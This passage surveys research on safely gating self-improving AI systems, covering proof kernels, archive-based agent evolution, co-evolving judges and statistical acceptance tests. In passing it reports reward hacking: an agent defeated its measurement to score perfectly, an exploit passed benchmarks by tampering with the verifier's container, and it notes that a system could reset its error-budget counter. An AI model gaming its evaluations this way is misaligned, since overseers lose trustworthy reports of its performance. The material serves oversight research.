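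Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove a closely related result, and their proof makes the difficulty concrete. Let p be a program that outputs 0, and call a replacement better if it outputs 1. Take any gate that always answers yes or no. A program can refer to its own code, so someone can write this one:

```
q:  ask the gate whether it accepts q as a replacement for p
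    if it does, output 0
    if it doesn't, output 1
```

If the gate accepts q, q is no better than p, so the gate has let a useless change through. If it rejects q, q is better than p, so the gate has missed an improvement. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help, and hiding its code only makes q harder to write. Moser and colleagues also formalized their main theorems in Lean.

How much this rules out depends on the premises. The third is hard to dispute. The second is right about safety, but some useful limits concern only the code, and Gumbau Mezquita notes that those are decidable. One objection to the first is that real computers are finite, and an algorithm can in principle check a fixed finite machine, though perhaps far too slowly to be useful. But by Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can confirm every statement that holds for all finite machines, and a self-modifying system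 might turn into any of them.

A kernel avoids the fourth premise. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it sorts lists, but this did not prevent the proof about "sort", because the kernel only had to check an argument about one program.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a system's safety can be certified to persist only if its behavior has stopped changing. This seems too strong when something restricts the changes. For instance, SEVerA's wrapped model calls keep their contracts through any amount of retraining, even though the program's outputs change. Gumbau Mezquita does discuss restrictions such as proof-carrying code, and fairly describes each as a sacrifice of generality, speed or exactness, but for many systems that sacrifice is acceptable.

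### The price of refusing

A system can refuse any change it can't prove to be an improvement, as the original Gödel machine does. This check is sound if the system's proof rules are sound, but a sound check may still reject every change.

Moser and colleagues show that requiring proofs excludes infinitely many real improvements. A program can list every provable improvement by generating all possible proofs and checking each one. No program can list every real improvement, because showing that q beats p includes showing that p never outputs 1, and p might run forever. If the list of provable improvements missed only finitely many real ones, a program could add those and list every real improvement, which is impossible.

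If every change had required a proof that it would help, the proof agents of Li and colleagues would still have solved only 31 held-out problems instead of 110, because nobody could have proved in advance that a repair loop would help.

Limits on time and on the number of candidates make the decision possible again. The gate runs every candidate under the time limit and picks one that scores higher than the current version. Its guarantee then covers the score under that limit, which can move in the opposite direction from the score that people care about. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which it always does. Here it is for ten tasks, where a slow answer is correct but arrives after the time limit:

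| Version | Fast correct answers | Slow correct answers | Wrong answers | Benchmark score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each of the five updates speeds up one answer and breaks another. The gate accepts them all, and the system ends up half as good as it was. This happens without any deliberate attempt to fool the gate. Occasional retests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

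### An archive of agents that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses benchmark scores in place of proofs, starts with one coding agent, a program built around a language model that never changes, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each iteration goes like this:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scores raise an agent's chance and existing children lower it, but the chance never falls to zero.
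2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks. Agents that still work go on to 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the best go on to another 140.

The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. A bad change does little harm because the earlier agents remain available. Scores dropped twice in the lineage of the best agent on SWE-bench, a collection of repair tasks from Python projects. A variant of the system that always built on its latest version did worse.

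After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Much of the gain carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. In a side experiment, one agent earned a perfect score by defeating the measurement instead of fixing the fault it measured.

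Choosing agents by their scores also inflated those scores. The gain was 24 points (14.0% to 38.0%) on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but 16.5 points on the whole benchmark.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the step that turns logs into a proposal is fixed, and people wrote it for coding tasks. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that step part of the code that agents can edit. The improvement on Polyglot, from 8.4% to 26.7%, was about the same as the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but results differed outside coding. In predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, the new system had a median test score of 0.710 over five runs, compared with 0.0 for the unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.590 for a version researchers had adapted by hand. The gap between 0.710 and 0.590 was not statistically significant, so the clearest benefit is that nobody had to adapt the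 system by hand. Some agents also gave themselves a persistent memory and a way to track their performance. Agents could not change the benchmarks or the scoring.

### When the evaluator changes too

Writing a paper has no test suite, so a system that improves at it needs a learned judge, and a judge that never changes may have faults that the writing agents learn to exploit. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the judges evolve along with the agents. The search runs in epochs, and one frozen judge grades all the work within each epoch. Meanwhile, the system develops challengers and scores them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with human or objective labels. At the end of the epoch, a challenger replaces the current judge only if it does better on the anchor. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old judge.

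The anchor plays the same role as the original checker in Milawa's chain, except that the comparison covers only a finite sample. If every estimated score is within η of the true anchor score, a new evaluator can be up to 2η worse than the one it replaces, and these losses can add up over several replacements. An evaluator that matches the anchor better can also still be easy to fool with work unlike anything in the anchor.

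For example, Iacob and colleagues found that a reviewer evolved without replacements accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. Their system collects the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer accepted and rewards later reviewers for rejecting them. The system then selected a reviewer that accepted both kinds at similar rates and agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time, with some loss of accuracy.

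On DeepSWE, a software benchmark with real tests, a coder that evolved alongside a changing code reviewer passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for one that evolved under the tests alone. In paper writing, a panel of four automated reviewers accepted 40.5% of the evolved writer's papers and 21.8% of the baseline's. The paper-writing result is weaker evidence because one of the four reviewers came from the same search and no human reviewers took part. The scoring and search code stayed fixed throughout.

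Verifiers can also be ordinary programs that a model writes for each task. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes such verifiers and was improved over 32 rounds, with one edit proposed in each. A mechanical check rejected edits that named a particular task or benchmark. An edit was kept only if the generated verifiers then agreed better with the official verdicts on a separate set of validation tasks, and four edits were kept. The finished system also agreed better with the official verdicts than seven other systems did on two benchmarks added after its main design was fixed. It scored 0.47 and 0.55, against 0.39 and 0.47 for the best alternatives, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. These results are good evidence for the system as a whole, but not for any single edit.

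Official verdicts can be wrong too. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on three major benchmarks, because the official verifiers ran their tests in a container that the agent could modify. They therefore used a verdict as a label only after the official verifier had passed a series of checks.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier–Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, compare verifiers on pairs of responses. One response in each pair is a copy of the other with a single property broken, for example by omitting required content or adding an unsupported claim. The method ranks verifiers by their accuracy on the kind of fault they detect worst. A verifier that picks the better response 95% of the time for two kinds of fault and 50% for a third would rank below one that picks it 75% of the time for all three.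 The first has the higher average, but it is only guessing on the third kind. A new verifier replaces the current one only if it does better on the same pairs.

Judges preferred the resulting answers to the same model's unaided answers 59.00% of the time for a smaller model and 57.19% for a larger one, where 50% would mean no difference. Most of the gain came from repairing each answer before returning it, and a smaller part came from the changes to the verifier. The rule also depends on the broken copies resembling the model's real mistakes.

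The source of the labels matters as much as the replacement rule. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) revises programs that check desktop tasks until their verdicts match a language model's judgments of recorded runs or a fixed budget runs out. Yet it found that such programs agree with people more closely than a language-model judge does. The revision loop discards disagreements that it attributes to the agent's own failures, but if it misjudges the cause, it could make a good checker worse.

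### How often a worthless change gets through

Suppose a system tests 32 changes, none of which has any effect, and each test has a 5% chance of passing its change by luck. If the tests are independent, the system rejects all 32 changes with probability 0.95^32, or about 19%, so it has about an 81% chance of accepting at least one. On average, it accepts 1.6 of them.

Many systems use a looser rule and accept any change that scores higher. Suppose the list synthesizer's old search order solves 40 of 100 tasks and the new one solves 46, with 10 tasks solved only by the new order and 4 only by the old. If the two orders were equally good, the new one would still win at least 10 of those 14 tasks about 9% of the time. The rule doesn't account for this and would accept the change.

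Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, found that 45.59% of the updates this rule accepted across three benchmarks and two language models made the agent worse. Such an update can also affect later rounds, because the system builds its next proposals on it.

### Error budgets that shrink

A system can limit the total risk by making each test stricter than the one before. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test on fresh data. The system chooses an overall error budget δ, and the kth test may wrongly pass a change with probability at most

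α_k = δ / (k(k + 1)).

Since 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first n allowances add up to δ(1 − 1/(n + 1)), which is below δ for any n. The chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't help is therefore at most δ, even if the tests aren't independent.

One suitable test works like a bet. The system starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new version solves a task, and multiplies it by 0.5 whenever only the old one does. If the new version is no better, the stake can't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The system may therefore check the stake after every task and accept the change as soon as the stake reaches 1/α. With 10 wins and 4 losses, the new search order has a stake of 1.5^10 × 0.5^4 ≈ 3.6. If δ is 5%, the first change a system tests needs a stake of 40 and the 32nd needs 21,120.

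The stricter tests need more data, but the amount grows more slowly than the strictness. Wu and colleagues give a bound for a simpler test, under which about 2,000 tasks are enough for an 80% chance of accepting a ten-point improvement at the first attempt, and about 3,900 are enough at the 32nd. For a two-point improvement, both figures are 25 times as large.

Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds, in which a system adjusted the settings of a numerical method. When the system accepted changes after a quick comparison on eight tasks, 76.5% of the runs included at least one accepted change that was not an improvement. Their demonstration on a real model consisted of only two attempts to improve an image classifier. The test accepted the first and rejected the second.

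*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) applies a shrinking budget to a language-model agent that edits three of its own settings, including how many steps it may take. Once the budget runs out, the agent keeps its current settings and may go on indefinitely without accepting a change, so the budget limits harm but doesn't ensure improvement.

### Using the same tasks again

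New test tasks take a lot of work to create, so most systems reuse one benchmark. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the parent agent reads the logs of its benchmark runs before it proposes a change. The new agent therefore depends partly on the tasks used to evaluate it, and a statistical test that assumes independence can accept worthless changes more often than it should.

In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) allow a benchmark to be reused by withholding the scores and telling the proposer only which candidate won, if any. The benchmark can then influence later proposals only through the record of past decisions. If each round offers K candidates, there are C(t − 1, p) × K^p possible records with p acceptances before round t, where C(t − 1, p) counts the ways to choose the rounds with acceptances. The method divides its error budget among all possible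 records, so the guarantee holds whichever one occurs.

The error allowances become tiny. Sun and colleagues' formula gives the smallest gain that the method can reliably detect. With an overall error rate of 5%, eight candidates a round, a benchmark of 10,000 tasks, and versions that differ on 5% of them, that gain is about 0.85 points in the first round and 2.3 points in round 200 after five acceptances. A system with many small improvements left to make would miss most of them.

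In experiments where a language model edited a machine-learning program for 200 rounds, up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under other rules were not real improvements. This method accepted no such changes, and its final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives. The guarantee fails if the proposer learns anything else about the tasks, for example from an unprotected log file.

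Gao and colleagues use a less demanding standard, which limits the expected share of accepted updates that are harmful instead of the chance of accepting even one harmful update. Each accepted update makes later tests easier to pass, because one mistake among ten acceptances is a smaller share than one among two. The share of accepted updates that made the agent worse fell from 45.59% to 2.78%, and the average final gain of 24.84 points was the highest of the methods they compared.

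Their guarantee holds only if the designer chooses a large enough correction for reused tasks. It also lets the designer tolerate small losses. If the tolerance is one point, ten accepted updates that each lose slightly less than that can lose almost ten points in total without any of them counting as an error.

### A kernel for correctness and tests for performance

A system can use both kinds of gate. People write down the properties that must never fail, such as "the output is an ordered permutation of the input", and the kernel checks every result against them. The system uses tests to choose among changes that affect only how many results it finds, how quickly and at what cost. For example, Li and colleagues use Lean to check their agents' proofs and benchmark scores to choose which agents continue.

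The list synthesizer would accept a new search order if it passes the tests. If a bad order passes by chance, users get fewer sorting programs, but every program labeled as verified still sorts. The kernel would check a new version of "insert" and every proof that depends on it. If the old and new versions of a helper meet the same contract, the synthesizer can use tests to choose the faster one.

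This division protects only what people have stated formally. A learned model might start writing programs that are correct but hard to maintain, or stop attempting a type of task that few users need, and neither change would violate an invariant. Tests could detect such changes only if somebody had thought to measure them. Tests can also miss rare faults. A change that causes a failure on one task in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of causing one in 1,000 test tasks.

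The tests also need protection. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget in a layer that no accepted change can rewrite. The count of past attempts belongs there too, because a system that could reset the count to 1 would get its whole error budget back. The combined design therefore has a larger trusted base than the kernel alone. People who want to change the evaluator later need a separate argument, because its earlier approvals don't justify the change.

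A benchmark also becomes less informative with each decision that the system learns from, so a system that improves itself for years will need new tasks from outside. A kernel, by contrast, can reject a million bad proofs of a theorem and still be just as reliable on the next one, unless one of them hits a bug.
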